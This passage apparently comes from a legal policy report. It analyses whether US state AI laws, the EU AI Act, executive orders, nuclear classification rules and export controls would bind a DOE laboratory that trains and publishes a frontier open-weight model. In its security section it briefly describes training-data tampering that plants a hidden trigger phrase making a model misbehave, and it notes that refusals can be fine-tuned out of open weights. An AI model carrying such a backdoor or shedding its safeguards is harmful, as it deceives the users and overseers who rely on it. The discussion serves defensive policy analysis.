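Only the state attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. If Arcee trained a frontier-scale model and published no report, it would break the law but face no such penalty. Safety staff who suffered retaliation could still sue Arcee.

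SB 53 does not prohibit open weights, but some of its duties are hard to apply to them. A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but may never discover an incident that involves a downloaded copy. Sharing a model privately could also count as deployment. Different companies run Argonne and Oak Ridge, so if Argonne gave Oak Ridge a copy for everyday research, Argonne would arguably be supplying a third party and would have to publish a report.

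### Counting later training

The 10^26 threshold applies to the combined compute of the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. If Argonne pretrained a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and spent another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. This definition works less well when two organisations share the training. Suppose a company used 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and Argonne then added 2 × 10^24. The total is just above 10^26, so the result looks like a frontier model, but neither party used that much itself. On the most natural reading, neither would have to publish anything. By the same reading, a laboratory that lightly tuned a company's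 frontier model would not become a frontier developer, though the company would remain one.

### SB 53 and federal work

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal entity and a frontier developer, which implies that a federal contractor can be a frontier developer. UChicago Argonne would not be exempt merely because its contract did not mention transparency reports, since the company could publish one without breaching the contract. But DOE could create a conflict by adding a term that forbids the company from sending safety information to a state. DOE would have less reason to add such a term to protect secret material, because SB 53 already lets developers redact documents to protect national security.

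The law also leaves "lawful activity of the federal government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk. This exclusion does not seem broad enough to exempt a contractor's whole project, though a contractor might argue that the whole project is federal activity. The exclusion clearly covers a military cyberattack that the government carries out with a model. But if someone downloaded Argonne's model and used it to make a pathogen, the harm would come from that person's activity, and a framework would still have to address that risk.

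### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53, including the definitions of frontier developer and large frontier developer and the rule for counting later training. Unlike SB 53, it defines "person", and the definition includes limited liability companies and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert".

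UChicago Argonne is a limited liability company, so the definition covers it. The word "nongovernmental" implies that the definition excludes DOE. The phrase about a group acting in concert might also avoid the gap in SB 53, because New York could treat Argonne and a partner as one person and add up their compute.

The act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Argonne's model would probably meet this test as soon as New Yorkers could download it, since the act defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy. The act exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities in New York, but this does not cover the University of Chicago. It might not cover Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island either, because the company that runs Brookhaven is not itself a university, although Stony Brook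 University is one of the partners behind it.

New York is stricter than California in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations by large developers. A large developer also has to file a disclosure statement with the state, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, which makes this requirement much closer to a licence than anything in SB 53.

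Illinois, where Argonne is located, has the newest of these laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's. From January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and give the state the full report on request. The disclosure and whistleblower duties take effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

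The Illinois General Assembly's bill for the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses "person" in its definitions. Under a general Illinois rule, "person" in a state statute may include public bodies, so DOE has a weaker argument there that the wording excludes it. The contractor has hardly any such argument.

### Attempts to override the state laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would displace state laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring doubted that the commission could do this without clear authority from Congress, and had seen no action from the commission by July 2026.

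Congress can override these laws but has not. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

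The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. New York's act will probably take effect first.

### Can a state regulate a federal laboratory?

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. From this the Supreme Court has derived a doctrine called intergovernmental immunity. Under the doctrine, a state may not regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against it or its contractors, unless Congress clearly consents. Several of the leading cases concern DOE nuclear sites.

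In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), Kentucky wanted federal facilities to obtain state air pollution permits. One was a uranium plant that belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE. The Clean Air Act required federal facilities to follow state pollution requirements to the same extent as any person. The Court held that this wording was not a clear enough consent to state permit requirements, even though the federal side accepted that its plants had to meet Kentucky's emission limits. Congress amended the act the next year to require permits.

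The dispute in *Hancock* was also over a procedural requirement, Kentucky's permits. This weakens any argument by Illinois that a transparency report is a small burden that leaves Argonne free to train any model it chooses. No AI statute contains even the ambiguous consent to state regulation that the Court found insufficient in 1976.

*Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) extends the protection to contractors. A worker fell from a scaffold at a DOE-owned, privately operated uranium plant in Ohio. Ohio awarded extra compensation to workers whose employers had broken a state safety rule. The Court allowed the award only because a 1936 federal law had let states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal property. Without such consent, it said, a federal facility performing a federal function is shielded from direct state regulation "even though the federal function is carried out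 by a private contractor", a description that fits Argonne well.

In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for contract workers at Hanford, a former plutonium site, to claim compensation. The law applied only to people doing federal work there, so it discriminated against the government. The state AI laws treat all frontier developers alike, so this decision would not invalidate them. It would matter if a state wrote a special rule for national laboratories.

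A state's best reply is that contractors are not the government. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Court let New Mexico tax companies that managed DOE facilities, including at Sandia and Los Alamos, because they were separate businesses with their own interests. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), it let North Dakota impose reporting and labelling rules on companies selling liquor to military bases. Reporting rules for AI models are at least slightly similar, but the liquor companies were running their own businesses, whereas UChicago Argonne operates a federal facility. The tax cases are also a weak guide, since a tax makes federal work more expensive but doesn't dictate how it is done.

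A closer case is *Boeing v. Movassaghi* (2014), in which a federal appeals court struck down a California law that imposed stricter cleanup standards on a contaminated site where Boeing was working for DOE. The judges reasoned that California was dictating how the contractor did the federal government's work, and that it made no difference that DOE had hired a company instead of using its own employees.

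Immunity should be strongest against a state that punished UChicago Argonne for breaking its safety framework, because the state would be controlling how DOE's programme operated. New York's disclosure statement has a similar problem. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Court held that Arkansas could not require a builder to hold a state licence before working on an air force base. The duty to publish a short transparency report is the most likely to survive, though even this would seem to fail under *Hancock*. These predictions rest on cases about pollution, injuries and liquor, and a court might treat AI differently.

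A contractor sued by a state could probably move the case to federal court under a law that protects people acting under federal officers. If the contractor were fined, federal contracting rules would generally forbid DOE to reimburse the fine unless the contractor incurred it by following the contract or written government instructions.

A company's immunity depends on whether it is doing federal work. Arcee would have little claim to immunity if it trained a model on rented chips and released it under its own name, even if DOE supplied advice and data. A company that trained its own commercial model on its share of Solstice would have a somewhat better argument, because the machine would be at a federal laboratory, but the training would still be the company's own work.

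### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act avoids the uncertainty about "person" by defining a provider as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The provider does not have to charge for the model or be based in the EU. DOE could therefore be a provider if it commissioned a model from Arcee and released it under DOE's name. If Arcee released the model under its own name, Arcee would be the provider.

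The EU AI Act specifically excludes foreign public authorities that use AI systems under law-enforcement or judicial cooperation agreements with the EU. This exclusion would be largely unnecessary if the act already left out foreign governments.

**Placing on the market** means supplying a model in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away. Publishing weights for download is a normal way to supply a model. DOE's best defence is that free publication by a research laboratory is not commercial. Under the Commission's general guidance on product law, how regularly an organisation supplies a product and what it intends help determine whether the supply is commercial, and non-profits can act commercially. A single release for scientists might well not count as commercial, but a series of models that DOE developed with industry, partly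 so that companies could build on them, probably would.

Training Argonne's model would take ten times the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The model's provider would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model would reach it. The provider would also have to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are heavier than SB 53's minimum and apply regardless of the provider's revenue.

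The EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some of its ordinary requirements, such as giving regulators technical documentation and appointing a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so Argonne would lose it if it released one. AuroraGPT's existing models are far too small to fall into that category.

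The act excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and research on a model before its release. Argonne could train and test its model internally without any duties under the act. Publishing the weights for any use would make it hard to claim that research was the only purpose. A research-only licence would strengthen the claim, but the model would no longer count as open-source under the act.

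Another exclusion covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. It would apply to a model that NNSA kept on El Capitan, but not to Argonne's public model, even if weapons scientists also used it.

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, an organisation that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Argonne could further train Llama 3.1-405B with up to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP without exceeding that threshold, which is more than 130 times the compute of any AuroraGPT run. If Argonne could not find out how much compute went into a model with systemic risk, the threshold would be a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the earlier example, where a company trained a model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and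 Argonne added 2 × 10^24, the company would remain responsible under EU rules even though California might have no frontier developer to regulate.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. DOE has no turnover in the ordinary sense, so €15 million would presumably be the limit.

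Collecting a fine from DOE would be close to impossible. The EU treaties make the Commission's fines directly enforceable only against "persons other than States". International law also protects a foreign state's government property from seizure, and DOE could claim immunity for its sovereign activities, though its claim would be weaker for commercial activities. UChicago Argonne is not a state, but the Commission would have to find assets it owns in Europe, because American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines. The University of Chicago has a centre in Paris, but a fine on its subsidiary would not automatically extend to the university's property.

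The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Such an order might persuade European websites to stop hosting the weights, but it would not remove copies people had already downloaded. Arcee, which presumably wants European customers, has much more reason than DOE to comply.

### The federal reporting duty that ended in 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They had to describe their training activities, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model weights. The requirement applied to "companies", a term that would have covered Arcee and probably UChicago Argonne, but not DOE.

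A second duty covered anyone with a very large computing cluster, including "other organizations or entities". The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with fast connections between the machines. El Capitan reaches less than half of that in dense 16-bit arithmetic, while Solstice as now planned would reach four times as much. Under this wording, Solstice's owner would probably have had to report it, though Commerce might have seen little sense in asking another department where its own computer was.

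Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models to work with agencies on national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Crowell & Moring notes that the order set no compute threshold and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models to cover. DOE or its contractor could choose whether to take part.

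The government can still use older powers. Mills reports that in June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. That instruction covered particular models from one company and created no general duty for a laboratory to test or report on its own. The federal requirements that bind Argonne are mostly the security and publication rules that DOE applies to itself.

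### Would the 2026 bills cover agencies?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed proposal. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, referred to House committees on July 23. The bill defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. UChicago Argonne would probably qualify if it released a model nationwide.

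It is unclear whether DOE would qualify. The bill does not define "entity", which is broader than "person" and could include an agency. The sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for agencies. But courts do not allow fines against the federal government unless Congress has clearly authorized them, and the word "entity" hardly does that. The Justice Department would also have to sue another department, when both answer to the President.

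The bill sorts developers by spending as well as revenue, with both measured over the previous three years:

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main added duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Risk framework and annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

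UChicago Argonne would easily meet the revenue test for a large developer, but probably not the spending test. DOE's Genesis awards total less than $1 billion, and Argonne received only part of that money. The contractor could meet the spending test if it paid for much of Solstice, because the bill counts capital spending. Otherwise, the bill would put the contractor in the lowest tier and remove the state laws that treat it as large. The bill would then not require Argonne to publish a framework or hire an auditor, even for a model as capable as a large company's.

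The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan's office describes this as the only way for "any federal actor" to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Read literally, that limit could stop DOE from ordering its own contractor to halt a dangerous training run. The sponsors probably did not intend that, and DOE could argue that it was using its rights under the contract. Congress could easily remove the doubt by stating how the power applies to models that agencies own.

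The Senate draft that Stan describes would impose a duty of care on AI firms and allow the government to block unsafe models. It seems to be aimed at companies, so it would cover Arcee and perhaps UChicago Argonne, but not DOE. An earlier proposal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have DOE run a mandatory testing programme for developers. If it applied to Argonne, DOE would be testing its own laboratory's models.

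### Coverage of the test case

The table assumes that UChicago Argonne trained the model at Argonne under DOE's direction. The last column shows how the laws would apply to a partner that itself trained and released a model of the same size.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | DOE | UChicago Argonne | Partner company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency and incident reports; risk framework if large | Probably not a "person", and immune | Covered by the wording, probably immune | Yes |
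| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same thresholds, with a link to New York | Similar, plus a disclosure statement if large | No | Covered by the wording, probably immune | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same thresholds | Similar, plus annual audits from 2028 if large | Immune | Covered by the wording, probably immune | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Commercial supply in the EU; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the weights | If it supplies the model under its own name; fines almost uncollectable | If it supplies the model under its own name; fines hard to collect | Yes |
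| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Over 10^26 FLOP | Report training, security and test results | Not for models | Probably, before January 2025 | Yes, before January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models the NSA director selects | None; participation is voluntary | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| FRONTIER Act, not enacted | Over 10^26 FLOP; more duties by revenue and spending | Transparency and incident reports; framework and audits if large | Unclear | Probably, in the lowest tier | Yes |

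## Federal rules on security, classification and release of weights

DOE and its laboratories must follow federal rules on agency AI, nuclear secrets, cybersecurity and exports, even where no AI safety law applies to them. Most of these rules predate large language models or concern how agencies use AI in their daily work. The open-weight model from the previous section, which UChicago Argonne trains with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, is a useful test of how much these rules would require.

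### The budget office's rules for agency AI

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, sets the general rules for AI at civilian agencies. It covers AI that agencies develop, use or buy, and AI that others develop on their behalf. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect areas such as people's rights, health and safety, or critical infrastructure.

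Whether a model is high-impact therefore depends on how the agency uses it. A simple program that controls a safety system at a nuclear site would qualify. M-25-21 has no threshold for compute or dangerous abilities, so a language model that could teach a novice to make a nerve agent would not qualify if DOE used it only to summarise papers.

Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it has to run tests that reflect real-world conditions and write an impact assessment. Someone at the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency has to monitor the system, train its operators and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe. If it can't meet these requirements, it has to stop using the AI.

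The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer has to recertify each waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency has to publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them.

Probably none of this would apply to Argonne's model. M-25-21 uses a statutory definition of "agency" that excludes government-owned, contractor-operated facilities, a category that covers every DOE laboratory except the National Energy Technology Laboratory. DOE itself is an agency, so a model that Argonne trained on DOE's behalf could still count. But M-25-21 also exempts the use of AI for basic or applied research, unless the purpose is to develop a particular application for an agency. A general-purpose model for outside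 scientists would fit this exemption fairly well, but an assistant for DOE's own staff might not.

The research exemption could matter even more for automated laboratories. M-25-21 presumes AI is high-impact when an agency relies on it for decisions about designing or using hazardous chemicals or biological agents, or for moving robots that could seriously injure someone. A Genesis Mission agent that ran chemistry experiments might do both, but DOE could still treat the work as exempt research.

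M-25-21 leans towards releasing model weights. Agencies have to share custom-built models and their weights across the government once they are in active use. Where practicable, they also have to publish their AI code, which seems to include weights, as open source. An agency may withhold a model if the law or a contract forbids sharing it, or if release would create "an identifiable risk" to national security, public safety or the agency's own operations. That exception is broad enough to cover a dangerous model, but M-25-21 does not require anyone to check for danger before publishing.

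### DOE's own AI policy

DOE's own policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), requires the department's chief AI officer to approve every high-impact use of generative AI before deployment. Existing uses had to comply or stop by April 2, 2026. The policy exempts all basic and applied research, including research aimed at an agency application, which M-25-21 does not exempt. For contractors' use of AI tools, it refers to existing rules, including the budget office's directives, although M-25-21's definition of an agency excludes contractor-operated laboratories.

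The policy's data rules are more relevant to a training run. Federal employees and contractors must follow the security markings on any data they use to train a model, and must consult an expert before using information they aren't sure is unclassified. They must also document where their data came from. If DOE builds a model itself, a security official must approve a rigorous security assessment before the department integrates the model into its systems. These requirements don't include testing whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

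The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) describes an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary, that must meet at least once a year. All its members must be federal employees. Laboratory staff may advise the board but not take part in its decisions, so the people who trained Argonne's model could not vote on a question about it. This keeps contractors from approving their own work, but the board would depend on them for most of its technical information. DOE identifies high-impact uses partly through self-reporting.

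### AI in national security systems

M-25-21 and DOE's policy both exclude AI that is part of a national security system. A model that NNSA trained on El Capitan for weapons work would almost certainly be excluded.

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024, directed DOE to develop the ability to test AI models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks. DOE was to act mainly through NNSA, which could use secret weapons data in the tests. A separate framework published with the memorandum set minimum safeguards for some uses of AI and banned others, including using it to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

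The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSPM-11 contains no comparable framework.

NSPM-11 ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems by September 3 and standard testing methods by October 3. The policy is to be as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate. NSPM-11 also requires national security agencies to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This would be relevant to a model that acted against its operators' intentions, but NSPM-11 itself specifies no test for such behaviour and no result that would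 stop a training run. A classified annex may add more.

### Restricted Data

The strictest limit on what DOE can publish comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which creates a category called Restricted Data. This category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. Unlike ordinary government information, which is open until an official classifies it, Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

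The government has applied the doctrine to people outside it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how the government classified the work of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources in 1976. In 1979 DOE sued the magazine *The Progressive* over a planned article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used public material and interviews, but the government argued that he had combined the ideas in a way nobody had disclosed before. A judge temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case later that year, after newspapers published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine.

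DOE's regulations make the legal definition of Restricted Data less sweeping in practice. Under the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the director of DOE's Office of Classification decides. The director must consider how widely known the information is, whether it would help terrorists or foreign weapons programmes, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. The director can't classify information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret. Basic physics, most civilian reactor technology and magnetic fusion are generally presumed unclassified, while detailed weapon designs are presumed to be Restricted Data.

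Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private party generates without a government contract. The decision must be in writing, and DOE must publish a notice in the *Federal Register*. A plausible new weapon design produced by Argonne's model would therefore be presumed secret at once, while classifying the same output from a company's model could require the Secretary's signature. For Genesis-Science-1, the procedure might depend on whether Arcee's unpublished agreement with DOE counts as a government contract.

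These regulations may expire. *Zero-Based Regulating*, a rule the Department of Energy issued in May 2026, adds conditional expiry dates to many of the department's regulations, including these. If they expired, the act would remain in force, but laboratories would lose the detailed procedures for applying it.

### When model weights would be secret

The regulations define classified matter as anything, physical or electronic, that "contains or reveals classified information". If NNSA trained a model on classified weapon designs, weights that let a user extract a design would meet this definition. The Maryland team found, using Frontier, that large models can memorise a passage after seeing it once. NNSA would therefore have to treat the weights as classified unless it had very good evidence that they revealed no classified information.

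Such evidence would be hard to produce. Testers could ask a million questions without finding one that reveals training data, and someone who fine-tuned the weights might recover more than any prompt would. But a model does not always reveal its training data, and the Office of Management and Budget warns agencies not to assume that a model carries the same confidentiality risks as the data used to develop it. A small model trained on thousands of simulation results might predict how a metal behaves under pressure without storing any single result. Whether that model was classified would then depend on the metal and the pressure, because DOE generally presumes that material properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are Restricted Data if they are mainly useful for weapons.

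The rules are less clear for a model that works out something secret after training only on open text. Zhang and Henderson argue that weights might be born secret if nuclear information is embedded in them and the public can retrieve it. The company behind a closed model could filter its answers, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. Filters on an open-weight model are unreliable because users can remove them.

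This argument is strongest for a model that readily gives a secret dimension or design when asked. It is weaker for a model that reaches the answer only after weeks of reasoning with separate physics software and an expert's help. That model's weights contain general skill in physics, and much of the secret comes from work done later, so calling the weights Restricted Data would come close to classifying the skill itself. A sensible test would be how much expertise and effort a user had to add, but DOE would need to set the minimum. Zhang and Henderson recommend that the government set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them.

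The courts might also treat a company differently from DOE. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms, but not weights, as speech. They also regard restrictions on releasing open models as a form of prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which American courts rarely allow. A company could raise these arguments if the government tried to block a release, but DOE does not have to overcome them to withhold its own model.

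Secrecy rules also make it difficult to publish the results of nuclear safety tests on AI models. People with access to Restricted Data are not allowed to confirm whether information in the open literature is classified or technically accurate. If a laboratory announced that a public model had correctly described part of a weapon, a bomb maker would know which answer to trust. Testers can give their results to DOE and the developer, but the public may learn little more than that a test took place.

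The act has no equivalent for biology or chemistry. An official could classify a particular model for other national security reasons, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

### Nuclear and AI export rules

Unclassified information can still be subject to export controls. DOE's Part 810 regulations restrict American assistance to foreign nuclear programmes, including the transfer of technology for reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. They generally authorise sharing less sensitive technology with many allied countries, but require specific approval from the Secretary of Energy to share it with countries such as China and Russia, or to share the most sensitive technology with almost anyone. The rules can also apply when a foreign national receives the technology inside the United States.

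Nobody can apply these distinctions to a public download, so DOE would have to decide before release whether the weights contained controlled technology. They realistically could, since the Genesis Mission's largest research award is for AI in nuclear energy, and reactor companies hold proprietary designs that would be useful for training. Part 810 exempts publicly available technology and the results of fundamental research, which would cover most of what a model learned from textbooks and papers. If publishing the weights made everything in them public, as a laboratory might argue, anyone could avoid the rules by publishing a reactor design.

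Part 810 would bind UChicago Argonne more clearly than DOE, because the definition of "person" that DOE takes from the Atomic Energy Act includes companies and most government agencies but excludes DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission.

The main attempt to control AI weights specifically was a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025, which required licences to export the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The rule had exempted published weights, and American export regulations generally exempt published software and technology. Commerce can still impose requirements on a particular developer, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

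Under these exemptions, a laboratory probably does not need a licence to publish its weights, unless they contain nuclear or other controlled technology, even though a company may need one to send unpublished weights to a single foreign customer. The exemptions make some sense because controls do little once information is public, but they provide no check on the decision to publish.

### Security while the model is training

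The executive order that created the Genesis Mission requires the Secretary of Energy to run the mission's platform in line with classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity standards. For outside partners, the order requires strict data access rules, compliance with export controls and "the highest standards of vetting". FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals* reported that the plan for adding outside datasets, due in March 2026, also had to include cybersecurity measures suited to the risk. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the order sets these conditions without citing any particular regulation.

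These requirements are useful even for a model whose weights DOE plans to publish. A thief who took an unfinished copy would have a model that the developers had not yet tested or trained to refuse dangerous requests. An intruder could also tamper with the training data so that the finished model behaved badly when a prompt contained a particular phrase, and DOE would then distribute the sabotaged model.

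Models become harder to secure as more people gain access to them. Organisations that contribute to the Genesis open models will receive early access for evaluation, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) portal. DOE could provide this access through a server it controls, which would be much safer than handing out copies of the weights.

The order does not require tests of what the model can do. DOE could follow every rule on passwords, vetting and data handling even if the model became able to help with a biological attack halfway through training.

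### Who would approve a release

DOE's material for Genesis-Science-1 would go through the department's release review before training. According to the Department of Energy plan, the department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information works with DOE's lawyers and the offices that fund the research to prevent unintended disclosures when data is released. The plan also requires consulting the lawyers about training on data with protective markings.

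Reviewers cannot read all the training text, though. At 400 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 300,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus. Most of the text would come from the public web, which the release review for DOE's data does not cover. That text could include information that is still classified, because unauthorised publication does not automatically declassify it. Software could search for known nuclear secrets, but a list detailed enough to find them all would itself be highly classified.

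After training, a classification expert would have to review the weights if they might contain Restricted Data. NNSA has the expertise to test the model for nuclear misuse. The rules assign nobody to test for chemical or biological misuse. Argonne could ask other laboratories with biodefence experts to do this, and it also has its own plans for such tests.

DOE or Argonne could also volunteer for the process in the June 2026 executive order on frontier models. The process gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Even a month would be useful for an open-weight model. But McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that classified tests of a model's cyber abilities determine whether the order covers it,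 so a model that was very good at virology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the process.

Several officials could then approve parts of the release. A classification officer could confirm that the weights contained no nuclear secrets, a security official could accept the cybersecurity risk, and lawyers could clear the rights to the data. If DOE also used the model for a high-impact use, its chief AI officer would have to approve that use. Neither M-25-21 nor DOE's AI policy names an official who must certify that a model's overall abilities are safe to publish. The Secretary has authority over the mission and could make that decision or assign it, preferably to someone whose programme did not depend on the release.

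Once the weights were public, DOE could remove them from its own website, warn users and publish a corrected version, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Declaring the weights Restricted Data then might worsen the problem by drawing attention to them.

### Comparison with company safety frameworks

The largest AI companies have published frameworks based on a model's abilities. The table compares the main features of those frameworks, as of 2025, with M-25-21 and DOE's published AI policy and compliance plan.

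| Subject | Leading companies | M-25-21 and DOE documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous abilities | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons, among other risks | No ability thresholds; safeguards depend on how DOE uses the model |
| Protection of weights | Anthropic and Google describe stronger security for more dangerous models | Protection depends on the sensitivity of the data and system |
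| Incidents | Some publish reports on misuse, and state laws require reports to officials | Staff report data spills and certain serious incidents internally |
| Outside evaluation | Some give government institutes or private groups access before release | High-impact uses need a reviewer within the agency |

A threshold is useful because the developer decides, before it has a finished model it wants to release, what evidence would require stronger safeguards. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DOE's documents contain nothing that would trigger a similar decision.

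OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 is a closer comparison because those models were open-weight. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. It then tested this version and concluded that even it did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. Argonne could copy this procedure at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. Such a test would be much more informative than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

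Company frameworks have serious weaknesses too. The companies choose their own thresholds, judge most of the evidence and can change the rules. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI can relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. DOE would be under less commercial pressure, though officials who had promised the White House a leading American model might be as reluctant as a company to delay it.

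### How much protection classified facilities offer

Defenders of the laboratories could reply that DOE has protected nuclear secrets for decades, while AI companies are relatively new to protecting secrets. The weapons laboratories have armed guards, security clearances and networks not connected to the internet. Anthropic stated in 2025 that its third level of security was meant to stop most attackers but not the most sophisticated state programmes. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that keeping weights from foreign adversaries would require "a level of security never seen before". NNSA's classified network would probably protect a model from theft by a foreign intelligence service better than a normal company data centre would.

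Classified facilities can still be compromised. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the atomic bomb. In July 2025, hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into NNSA systems, though there was no public evidence that they obtained classified information. NSPM-11 also orders agencies to set up exchanges for sharing data and models across several secure networks. The exchanges would let agencies reuse one another's work, but each extra copy of the weights would give attackers another target.

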